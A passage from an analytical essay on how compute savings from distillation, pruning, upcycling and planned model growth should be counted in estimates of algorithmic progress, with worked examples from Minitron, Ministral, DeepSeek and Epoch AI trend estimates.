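Here Nₛ and Nₜ are the numbers of parameters in the student and teacher. Dₛ is the number of tokens the student trains on, Dₜₛ is the number the teacher processes to train the student (normally the same as Dₛ), and Dₜ is the number the teacher itself trained on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. The second is the compute for the teacher's forward passes, which take only 2N operations per token because the teacher's weights don't change.

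The teacher's forward passes take more compute than the student's training if the teacher is more than three times as large as the student. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to classify web documents from 82 billion tokens of text that a 32-billion-parameter model had labelled. Training the student took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the teacher's forward passes took about 5.2 × 10²¹, or 21 times as much. The true ratio is probably higher, because the developers gave the student shorter instructions and answers than the teacher had used.

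A developer can save the teacher's outputs and use them for several students, so the forward passes need to happen only once.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. The results fit a formula of this form:

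Lₛ = Lₜ + g × (A/Nₛ^α + B/Dₛ^β)^γ

Lₛ is the student's loss on real text, and Lₜ is the teacher's. The factor g depends on Lₜ and on the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. The other letters are fitted constants. The teacher's size and training length affect the student's loss only through Lₜ.

A better teacher lowers Lₜ but raises g, because the student finds it harder to imitate. Past a certain point the rise in g outweighs the fall in Lₜ, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites newer work by Lu and Liu with a similar pattern, in which small or undertrained teachers improve larger students while stronger teachers stop helping or do harm. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a larger teacher also uses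 compute that could have gone to more student training.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training under four ways of charging for the teacher:

| Situation | Teacher's forward passes | Teacher's training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and its outputs are effectively free | Not counted | Not counted |
| Teacher exists already, or is needed for other purposes | Counted | Not counted |
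| Teacher must be trained, but its saved outputs serve many students | Not counted | Counted |
| Teacher must be trained for one student | Counted | Counted |

The second row corresponds to the marginal count and the last to the full count.

If the teacher already exists, distillation on a modest budget gives a better student than ordinary training does. Ordinary training catches up with enough budget, which takes more for larger students. The head start from upcycling also mattered less as training went on.

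If the teacher's training compute is counted, the best student always has a higher loss than an ordinarily trained model with the same total compute. The full gain for a single student is therefore below 1×. Busbridge and colleagues say we should expect this, because otherwise distillation would beat training directly on the data. That argument is weaker evidence than their fitted results, because planned stacking is also indirect, yet it beats direct training even when all the compute is counted.

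Distillation may still save compute overall if one teacher serves several students. In an invented example, training a 3-billion-parameter teacher on 60 billion tokens uses 10.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A 1-billion-parameter student needs 50 billion tokens with distillation, which uses 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for its training and 3 × 10²⁰ for the teacher's forward passes. Without distillation it would need 150 billion tokens, or 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Each student therefore saves 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the total savings exceed the teacher's training compute with the fourth student. If the developer stores the teacher's outputs and reuses them, distillation uses less compute overall with the third.

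### How a 40-fold saving becomes 1.8-fold

The Minitron paper reports a much larger saving in training tokens than in compute. Muralidharan and colleagues pruned Nemotron-4, a model with 15 billion parameters, to make models with 8 and 4 billion, and retrained each on 94 billion tokens. An earlier Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters was trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many. The compute saving for the whole family, meaning the original and the two pruned models, is only 1.8×.

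The difference comes from the 15-billion-parameter model. One training step takes 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the largest model, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for the middle one and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the smallest. If all three train from scratch for the same number of steps, the total is proportional to 4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 8.1. With pruning, the smaller two need a fortieth as many steps:

4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40 = 4.49

and 8.1/4.49 = 1.8. Even if the two smaller models were free, the family's saving could only reach 8.1/4.4 = 1.84×. When every model would otherwise train on the same number of tokens, the saving can't exceed the combined size of the family divided by the size of its largest member.

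The calculation assumes that the small models would have trained on 8 trillion tokens, as the large one did. But the 40-fold figure comes from a model trained on 3.8 trillion. If both small models had trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, the family's saving would be about 1.4×.

Muralidharan and colleagues also leave two uses of compute out of this sum. The first is the teacher's forward passes, which take a third of 4.4, or about 1.5 units per step, more than the 4-billion-parameter student's own training. Including them lowers the saving per model from 40× to 25× for the 8-billion-parameter model and 18× for the 4-billion-parameter one. The second is the search for a design. Before the main retraining, the developers trained 15 candidates for the 8-billion-parameter model and 18 for the 4-billion-parameter one on 1.8 billion tokens each, which adds about 30% to the tokens. Including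 both would lower the family's saving only slightly, to about 1.75×.

| Comparison for Minitron | Gain |
|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, tokens only | 40× |
| Same model, with the teacher's forward passes | 25× |
| Whole family of three | 1.8× |
| 8-billion-parameter model alone, with its parent's training | 0.56× |

The last row assumes again that both sizes would train from scratch on the same number of tokens.

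None of these is a strict compute-equivalent gain, because the models compared didn't perform equally well. Minitron's larger model scored 63.8 on MMLU and the older Nvidia model scored 54.7, but the Minitron model also had newer training data.

A smaller test in the same paper is better controlled. A 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 150 billion tokens scored 24.4 on MMLU, about what guessing would give. A pruned and distilled model of the same size scored 37.8 after 100 billion tokens. Muralidharan and colleagues treat these as equal amounts of compute. But by the formula above, distilling from this teacher takes 2.2 times as much compute per token, so 100 billion distilled tokens should be compared with about 220 billion from scratch. The distilled model still does better for the same compute, since a model trained from scratch on 400 billion tokens scored only 26.2. However,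 this comparison counts only marginal compute and leaves out the parent's training.

### Giving the scratch model the whole budget

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained their own parent model, with 8 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens, so they knew everything that went into it. They pruned it by half and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. They then trained the same small designs from random weights, once on 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in percent.

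| Pruning method | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, fewer layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP, narrower layers | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA, learned choice of parts | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, single weights set to zero | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

Pruned models beat models trained from scratch in every comparison that did not count the parent's training. When the model trained from scratch also got the parent's tokens, it beat both versions of Minitron, but FLAP and Sheared LLaMA kept small leads over it. Xu, Lu and colleagues conclude that a longer training run from scratch can match structured pruning.

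Those leads might disappear at equal compute. The parent model was almost twice as large and trained on 200 billion tokens, so the pruning route used about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, including the parent's training, while the longer scratch run used only 6.8 × 10²¹. With the same compute as the pruning route, the scratch model could have trained on about 400 billion tokens.

Sparse pruning is different because the zeroed weights still take part in the arithmetic on ordinary hardware, so training on equal tokens takes roughly equal compute. Wanda's lead of 0.9 points therefore suggests a small saving even on the full count. This saving has little practical value for now, because the sparse model runs no faster than its parent, and training the parent on all 250 billion tokens would have taken the same compute and presumably given a better model.

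### Model families from 2025 and 2026

The French company Mistral made its Ministral 3 models by repeated pruning and distillation (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, *Ministral 3*, 2026). It pruned a 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral Small 3.1, to 14 billion parameters and trained the result to match the original's predictions. It then pruned the 14-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and the 8-billion-parameter model to 3 billion, using the 24-billion-parameter model as the teacher each time.

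The models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, while the Qwen 3 family trained on 36 trillion. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 82.0 on a revised version of MMLU, compared with 83.7 for the Qwen model of the same size, and 67.6 on a mathematics test, compared with 62.0.

Using a twelfth of the tokens reduces compute by less than a factor of twelve, because the teacher's forward passes add 57% to the training compute of the 14-billion-parameter model and 267% to that of the smallest. Distilling on 3 trillion tokens would use about 7.6 and 3.3 times less compute, respectively, than training models of the same sizes on 36 trillion tokens. Rival models are also uncertain baselines because, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), developers increasingly pretrain the best small models by distillation.

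Liu and colleagues don't give the parent's training compute, so the full count is unknown. But if each of the three models used the maximum of 3 trillion tokens, pretraining them and running the parent's forward passes would take as much compute as training the parent on about 6 trillion tokens. If the parent trained on more than that, its training accounts for most of the total. Later training also used Mistral Medium 3 as a teacher, and its compute isn't given either. Mistral tried this stronger model as the pretraining teacher too, but got worse students, which fits the capacity gap.

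Nvidia has since claimed much larger savings. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) trained models with 9 and 6 billion parameters inside a 12-billion-parameter parent, with all three sharing weights. A single run of 110 billion tokens produced both smaller models, which they call a 360-fold reduction compared with training from scratch. Since 360 × 110 billion is about 40 trillion, the comparison appears to be with two scratch runs of 20 trillion tokens each, and it leaves out the parent's training. If the parent also trained on 20 trillion tokens, counting its training limits the saving for the family to at most (12 + 9 + 6)/12 = 2.25×. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeat the 360-fold claim for two mixture-of-experts models made from a larger one. The maximum saving for that family, calculated from active parameters, is about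 2.3×.

### Why reuse through outputs is hard to trace

To reuse weights, a developer needs a copy of them and must fit the new network to their shape. The source is often public. For example, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes how Nvidia pruned Meta's Llama 3.1 to make Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B. A developer can use generated text to train a network of any shape, and the text is hard to tell apart from other text once mixed into a large dataset.

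The finished model may not show signs of having had a teacher either. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether distillation explains a similarity in how small language models represent true and false statements. It compared Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by pruning and distillation, with TinyLlama, a model of similar size and design trained without a teacher. The two scored 0.831 on the main measure, and TinyLlama fitted the shared pattern better. The test covered only one property, so others might still show signs of distillation.

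Another method compares the words and phrases that models use unusually often. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that such comparisons suggest the Chinese company DeepSeek switched from training on outputs of OpenAI's models to training on outputs of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give these comparisons. Companies that sell access to their models have better evidence, because they can see the requests. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on outputs from its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, based on an alleged 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each.

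Even when the teacher model is known, its compute may not be, because companies with closed models rarely publish the number of parameters or training tokens. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the second and third terms of the formula. Some reuse is also unintended. The public web now includes generated text, so a model that starts from random weights may still learn from earlier models' outputs, in which case it has not, strictly speaking, been trained from scratch.

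### Catching up with other companies' models

Epoch AI asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by using that compute more efficiently. These companies could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI doubts that inventing or copying methods helps them much more than it helps the leaders, who also have talented researchers and can copy in return. Training on the leaders' outputs favors the companies with less compute more, because it gives them abilities that the leaders already have.

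Distillation can require little data. DeepSeek trained several Qwen models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, or some 4 billion tokens. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 62.1%, against 71.5% for R1.

By the formula above, generating those tokens and training the 32-billion-parameter student took about 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so counting the teacher's training raises the total nearly 4,000-fold, even before adding the training of the Qwen model the student started from.

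Epoch AI guesses that distillation could cut the compute a company needs for general abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. That is much less than the savings on the mathematics test MATH, which come to several orders of magnitude, though savings on GPQA are also only severalfold. Across a wider range of tests, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because Olmo 3's developers made other improvements as well.

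That marginal estimate leaves out the teacher's training, which suits a question about competition because the weaker company doesn't pay for it. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere, and that small students lose much of the teacher's ability. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student scored only 28.9% on AIME. Companies would probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own to build models that reason well across many kinds of tasks. The leaders could also keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers.

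## Arguments for and against counting the savings as algorithmic progress

A distilled model can take little compute to train because another developer has already trained its teacher. Whether this saving counts as algorithmic progress depends partly on what the term is supposed to measure, and few researchers have argued the point directly. Those who leave out the source model's compute usually give practical reasons. Mallik and colleagues leave it out because developers often publish a model's weights without saying how much training went into them. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling Pretrained Checkpoints*, call the compute behind existing models a "sunk" cost and want to recover it because many of those models are underused. These are good reasons to reuse a model, but they don't show that methods have improved. Arguments on that question have to come mostly from definitions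 and experimental results.

### A growth schedule is a way of training

The simplest argument for counting a saving applies to growth that a developer plans in advance:

1. Algorithmic progress is a fall in the compute needed for a given performance, through better methods.
2. A schedule that enlarges a model partway through training is a training method.
3. Some of these schedules reach a given performance with less compute than full-size training, even counting everything spent on the small model.
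4. The saving is therefore algorithmic progress.

Premise 1 is close to standard. Anson Ho defines progress nearly the same way in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, but calls it "software progress" because better data can also cause it.

In a planned run, the small model is only an intermediate state. This is a reply to a possible objection to premise 2, that growth involves two models and the larger one inherits its abilities. Developers already change the learning rate and the mix of data during a run, and nobody treats the half-trained model at each change as a separate source. Adding layers is a bigger change of the same kind. The small model's training does contribute to the gain, since stacking untrained layers gives none, but the full count includes that training.

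Premise 3 is the weakest because it depends on experiments with conflicting results. The 1.55× gain for a 7-billion-parameter model comes from runs that hadn't finished their training schedules, and in the small tests that did finish, most of the gain had disappeared after 24 hours. Mallik and colleagues, who use the marginal count, also find limits on training length and model size. They add that the same size limit is present in earlier published results but went unreported.

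A saving that disappears in longer runs still benefits developers who want only the performance of a shorter run. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also varies with scale. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) separates improvements whose effect holds or increases with scale from tricks that work only at one scale. If model growth turns out to help only within a narrow range of scales, it belongs with the tricks, and a single figure for its gain would be misleading.

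### Knowing how to reuse a model is an invention

That argument doesn't cover the reuse of existing models, where the full gain is often below 1×, but a broader one does. Before methods such as Net2Net, a developer who had a trained network and wanted a wider one usually trained the wider one from scratch. After Net2Net, the same developer could use the same trained network to get the wider one with less new compute. The stock of trained models hadn't changed, so the difference came from knowledge, and "better methods" ordinarily means knowledge that lets people do more.

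The argument is convincing when it compares two ways of reusing the same model. Mallik and colleagues' method beat Net2Net, and both started from the same source model, so the compute used to train that model cancels out of the comparison. They also studied how to choose the training settings for a grown network. On a small test problem, the best settings for the source worked less and less well as the target got larger. But a known rule for adjusting them to the network's width came close to the best settings found by an extensive search, so a developer who knows the rule can skip the search.

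It is less convincing as a reason to count the whole saving over training from scratch. In the invented example used earlier, training from scratch takes 1.00 unit of compute, the source took 0.50 and the target needs another 0.55. The new compute a developer needs then depends on two things:

| | No trained source | Trained source available |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know how to reuse it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
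| Knows how to reuse it | 1.00 | 0.55 |

A developer who knows the reuse method but has no source model would train from scratch, because training both models takes 1.05. The saving of 0.45 appears only when the developer has both. All the credit for it seems to belong to whichever came second, the method or the source model. Splitting the saving evenly would be a convention, like the shared count. So the invention argument shows that better reuse methods are progress, but not how much of the saving they account for.

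### Trained models as capital

The main argument against the marginal count is an analogy with economic growth. A bakery can produce more bread per worker because it has found a better way to bake, or because it has bought a second oven. Economists try to keep these apart, since only the first is an improvement in technology. Applied to trained models, the argument runs as follows:

1. A trained model takes compute to make, and it lasts.
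2. A developer who has one needs less new compute for the next model.
3. The marginal count includes the new compute and leaves out the old.
4. A falling marginal count can therefore come from a growing stock of old models, with no improvement in methods.

Matthew Barnett doesn't draw the comparison with capital, but comes close to it in Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023). Barnett defines a model's adjusted compute as the compute that training from scratch would need to match it. Each year, a developer trains a new model with help from last year's:

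Aₙ = Cₙ + α × Aₙ₋₁

Here Cₙ is the new compute in year n, Aₙ is the adjusted compute, and α is the share of the old model's adjusted compute that carries over, which Barnett takes to be between 0 and 1. The ratio Aₙ/Cₙ is the marginal gain. If new compute grows by a factor of r each year, the ratio settles at

r/(r − α).

Even with perfect carry-over (α = 1), compute growth of 4.2× a year gives a gain of only 1.3×, because each new run is much larger than all the earlier ones combined. The gain is also a one-off, because once the ratio has settled, reuse continues every year but no longer improves efficiency.

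The model also illustrates the danger of the marginal count, which can make algorithmic progress appear to speed up just because spending growth slows. Suppose budgets stop growing, so that compute increases only as hardware gets cheaper, at about 1.3× a year. Barnett's limit for the gain is then about 4×. The marginal gain would roughly triple over the following years even without any new inventions, only because old models would be larger relative to new runs.

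A rise in α is different, because it means developers are getting more out of the same old models. For a single round of reuse, α can be calculated from the three quantities in the invented example:

α = (C₀ − Cₜ)/Cₛ

This is the new compute saved for each unit of compute in the source. The full gain is above 1× exactly when α is above 1. The table applies the formula to cases from earlier sections. The values are rough, and several depend on estimates of the source's compute.

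| Case | New compute saved per unit of source compute |
|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, planned stacking | 43 |
| BERT-Base from BERT-Small (220,000 steps) | 3.7 |
| Invented example | 0.9 |
| GPT2-Medium from GPT2-Base | 0.8 |
| Upcycled 1-billion-parameter model, 10 billion more tokens | 0.1 |

The capital argument fits cases where α is below 1. Reusing the source model then saves less compute than it took to train, as expected if reuse only carries past compute forward. The argument fits planned stacking badly, because one unit of early training there replaced dozens of later units. The α estimate of 43 comes from unfinished runs, but even if the true full gain were only 1.1×, α would be about 12. Something about the order of training must be saving compute, and that order is part of the method.

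Capital can also become outdated. In Barnett's second model of weight reuse, a new AI model gets only part of the benefit of the latest methods because it inherits an older design. If the effective compute of the largest runs grows 10.5× a year, as in Barnett's figures, reusing weights in this model beats starting afresh only if the new AI model keeps more than about 90% (1 − 1/10.5) of the latest methods' efficiency. OpenAI Five may be a real example, since it stopped improving at a lower level than the clean rerun.

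The analogy is weak in one respect, because only one bakery can use an oven, while any number of developers can use copies of the same weights. This makes a trained model more like a recipe. The usual measure already ignores the compute used to find recipes, such as the search that produced EfficientNet. Someone who accepts that exclusion needs a reason to include the compute used to train reused weights.

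Reused weights can be treated differently from reused designs because a model with a reused design must still be trained in full, and all of that training is counted, whereas reusing weights skips part of the training the measure is supposed to count. Not everyone will find this reason decisive. One could consistently include the compute for both design search and source models, and so measure the compute used in the whole research effort. Leaving both out would lead to absurd results, as the example of a copied model below shows.

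### Savings that depend on what a developer has

Barnett points out that if reuse became common, training a leading model without access to the previous ones might get harder. A saving that only the owners of a strong model can obtain is weak evidence of how far the field's methods have advanced.

Unequal benefits alone aren't enough reason to exclude the savings, because ordinary algorithmic progress has them too. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that progress has probably helped developers of large models more than developers of small ones, because the biggest improvements save more at larger scales. Researchers still count the Transformer as progress, even though its savings depend on scale. But at any given scale, the Transformer's gain is the same for everyone who trains one. With reuse, two developers using the same method at the same scale can have gains of 1.82× and 0.95×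 solely because the first already has a source model and the second doesn't.

If the source model is public, every developer can get the larger gain, and the access argument is much weaker. But measured progress then depends on companies' decisions to release their weights, which can change. In "Keeping up with the GPTs", Epoch AI notes that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's success with open ones, while Alibaba had shown signs of moving toward closed models. It would be strange to say that algorithms get better or worse when a company publishes or withdraws a model.

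The remaining argument against the marginal count is that it hides compute. According to Ho, researchers using distillation or synthetic data usually record only the small model's training compute and leave out the large model's, so they find a big efficiency gain. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute. If the small loss of ability doesn't matter, that is a gain of about 33×. Including BERT's own training brings the total to 1.03 times BERT's compute, which reduces the gain to 0.97×.

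Suppose developers make five such models from BERT. A dataset of marginal figures would contain five separate 33-fold gains. But BERT and the five models together take 1 + 5 × 0.03 = 1.15 times BERT's compute, while training five models from scratch would take 5 times, so the group's saving is about 4.3×. The 33× figure correctly measures the saving in new compute for each developer, but it doesn't measure how much the field's methods improved.

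Multiplying a marginal gain by total compute is a further error, because it counts the source model's training twice, once as compute and again as efficiency. In the invented example, the developer uses 1.05 units in total to get a model that would take 1.00 from scratch. Multiplying the target's 0.55 units by the marginal gain of 1.82 correctly gives 1.00 unit of effective compute, as does multiplying all 1.05 units by the full gain of 0.95. Multiplying all 1.05 units by the marginal gain gives 1.91.

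Steven Byrnes suspects a similar double count in gains from chip utilisation. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, utilisation drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and clever programming brings it back to 60%. The company might report the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. A forecaster who had already counted the extra chips at 60% utilisation would then count part of their contribution twice.

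### Copying, deleting and giving away

Three imaginary cases help to separate these arguments. They are illustrations, and nobody has run them as experiments.

A developer could copy the finished 70-billion-parameter Apertus model and release it under a new name. Training it from scratch took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, and copying takes no training compute, so the marginal gain is infinite even though no algorithm has improved. Requiring the new model to be better than the old one doesn't help much. If the developer trains the copy on another 4 million tokens, using 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, it might become very slightly better, and the marginal gain would still be nearly 4 million. The full gain would be 1×, which is the sensible answer.

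A defender of the marginal count could reply that the proper comparison is with other ways of reusing the same model, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning. Every method then starts from that model without counting its training compute, so copying earns no credit. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim from a gain over training from scratch to a gain over other ways of reusing a model.

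Next, suppose that every trained model disappears, along with all the text they generated. Researchers keep their knowledge, their code and the rest of their data. Planned growth would save as much compute as before, because it starts from random weights. For later reuse, as with Apriel, the total would now include the compute needed to train the source model. Distillation could save compute only if the new teacher was used to train several students.

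The savings from planned growth come entirely from the method, while the savings from reusing an existing model usually come partly from the method and partly from compute already spent on that model. Distillation shows that some of the savings from earlier compute can remain even after the original model's training is counted, if that compute is divided among enough later models.

Finally, suppose a laboratory with no trained models receives a complete description of a reuse method. If the method is planned growth, the laboratory benefits as much as anyone with the same budget. If the method needs an existing model, the laboratory has to rely on someone else's. It could download open weights, or pay for access to a closed model and train on its outputs if the owner allows it. Otherwise, it can't use the method until it has trained a model worth reusing.

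Deleting the old models would leave some of their contribution in place, because developers often use trained models to pick out the best web pages for training. The chosen pages are mostly human writing, so they would survive the deletion, even though selecting them took compute and an earlier model. A well-filtered dataset is therefore partly a product of past computation. Hardly anyone counts that computation toward a new model's total, and how to treat data has become a separate dispute.

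### The parallel dispute over data

Beren Millidge has argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Ho considers this the best case for the view and summarises the evidence. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend heavily on it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Ho thinks the strongest part of the case is synthetic data and distillation, because these can sharply cut a model's own training compute. But Ho isn't sure that data explains enough, since some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

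Byrnes divides progress in language models into five categories:

- improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as network designs and optimisers
- techniques that allow longer inputs
- optimisations for particular hardware and training setups
- data-related improvements
- changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as training models to reason at length

Byrnes classifies distillation, both from larger models to smaller ones and from long reasoning to short, as data, together with material that companies pay human experts to write. But in the discussion under the essay, Byrnes denied wanting to suggest that improvements outside the core algorithm don't count. Byrnes also says that better data makes training more efficient "at least for the companies that have this kind of proprietary data on hand", a condition that also applies to reused models.

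Byrnes doesn't say which of the five categories model growth belongs in. Planned growth seems to fit the core algorithm category, because it changes the training procedure. Reusing someone else's weights doesn't fit any of the five very well.

One commenter in that discussion objected to the line between algorithms and data, arguing that better synthetic data comes from better algorithms and so should count as algorithmic. The commenter's example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself. That case resembles planned growth more than distillation. AlphaGo Zero generated its data within its own training, so one could repeat that training even with every earlier model deleted. A student that learns from a finished commercial model could not be trained again without that model or its outputs.

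The same commenter pointed out that data and algorithms can depend on each other. For example, practice problems for training a model to reason are useless without a reinforcement learning method that can learn from them, so it is hard to say which of the two caused more of the improvement. The same difficulty arises in the table above, where neither the source nor the knowledge saved anything alone.

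Byrnes and the commenter also disagreed about whether distillation can explain continuing progress. The commenter thought that inventing distillation gives small models a one-time improvement, after which they improve only as fast as the large models they learn from. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep costs falling. If one developer distils an older Claude model into 100 billion parameters and another distils a newer, better one into 40 billion, the two smaller models might perform equally well, and the second is cheaper to run. The commenter agreed that this largely measures improvement in data.

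Barnett's equation helps explain why both were partly right. With a fixed method of reuse, the proportional benefit settles at a constant, as the commenter expected, but the amount that carries over still grows every year because the old models keep getting better, as Byrnes said. That continuing improvement comes from whatever made the teacher models better, which might be new algorithms or simply more compute, so attributing all of it to distillation would overstate how much the distillation method contributed.

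Another comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, gives an example of a large efficiency gain without reuse. The commenter, who says an AI model wrote most of the text under heavy human revision, reports that DeepMind's Gopher matched two later model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a sentence-completion test with about a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes answered that Gopher had about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the gap. No one has tested whether it does. The example shows that developers can differ tenfold in efficiency for reasons unrelated to reused models, but it can't show progress over time, because Gopher is older than the other two families.

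Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* takes a more controlled approach, using records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Entrants all use the same data and roughly the same model size, so their improvements can't come from a better dataset. Gundlach estimates the gain at about 1.6× a year. Gundlach also looks at a replication of GPT-2 that matched the original on one test after training on less than 30 billion tokens of carefully filtered text. The original had probably processed about 100 billion tokens. Part of that difference arises because GPT-2 went over the same text many times. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the size of the dataset held fixed, accounts for a factor of 2 to 4.

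The same approach would work for reused models. To measure how much a method contributes, researchers can hold fixed everything the developer starts with, including trained models. A training speedrun would be pointless if one entrant could start with a finished model and the others started with random weights. It would be fair if everyone started with the same half-trained model, but it would then measure skill at reuse.

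### Progress for whom

Some of the disagreement arises because "algorithmic progress" can mean two things, which Scher (2025) separates in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models for a given amount of compute. Scher notes that distillation and synthetic data might speed up catch-up progress, because a model that reaches a new level can then produce training data for smaller ones.

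There is a strong case for using the marginal count to measure catch-up, because the company catching up doesn't pay for its rival's training. In a reply to Scher, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says that estimates based only on pretraining are too low as measures of catch-up because they leave out distillation and post-training.

The same saving matters much less at the frontier. Ho observes that distillation doesn't fit the usual idea of effective compute. Normally, a method that halves the compute needed for an existing level of performance also lets a developer reach a higher level with the old budget. Distillation gives only the first benefit. If the largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce its abilities in a model that uses less compute, but it doesn't let a developer surpass them by spending another 10²⁵ FLOP. Planned growth doesn't have this limit,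 because its source model is weaker than its target.

The distinction isn't sharp, because leading companies also learn from their own earlier models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5. A commenter under Scher's post raised a similar possibility for GPT-5, citing a forecast that OpenAI could not build it without first using about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train GPT-4.5. If these guesses about unpublished training methods are right, a competitor who saw only the later model's training compute would badly underestimate the compute needed to build such a model from scratch.

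## How published trend estimates treat reused models

Researchers who estimate yearly rates of algorithmic progress have treated reused models in different ways, usually without discussing the choice at length.

Three estimates for language models measure different kinds of progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the historical baseline for pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures progress among the most capable models. Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models falls. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published Scher's estimate in December 2025.

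| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute | Compute figure | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 2.7× | Parameters and dataset size | Excluded |
| Most capable models | about 6× (range 1× to 50×) | Final training run | Excluded; about 5× with them included |
| Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | Mostly pretraining only | Included, at their own compute |

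None of the three estimates mentions models grown or upcycled from earlier ones. They also differ in period, performance measure and method, so the gap between 2.7× and 60× doesn't measure how much reuse contributes.

### The historical baseline

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to analyse 231 of them. Their measure of performance is the loss on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. For each model they recorded the number of parameters N, the size of the training dataset D and the publication date Y. They then fitted this formula:

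L = A × N^(−α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + B × D^(−β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

The first term is the loss from limited model size, which shrinks as N grows, and the second is the loss from limited data, which shrinks as D grows. Both also shrink with each year after the reference year Y₀, so one year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(a/α) and D by e^(b/β).

The fitted values are a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040, which give a/α = 0.06 and b/β = 0.90. Since compute is about 6ND, the two rates add up to 0.96, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^0.96 = 2.6 a year. The halving time is 12 × ln 2 / 0.96 = 8.7 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months after refitting the formula to many random resamplings of the data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The abstract of the conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to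 22 months, which is wider.

Almost all the progress in these values comes from the data term, but the split between the two terms isn't reliable. Resamplings with a high value of *a* tend to have a low value of *b*, so the data constrain the total much better than either part. The formula also can't separate better use of data from better data.

Physical compute is not a direct input to the fit and appears only at the end, when the 6ND formula combines the two rates. D is the size of the dataset, so a model that makes ten passes over its data has the same D as one that makes a single pass. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the number of tokens processed instead, the central halving time ranged from 3.5 to about 9 months, depending mainly on how they treated models whose number of passes was unknown.

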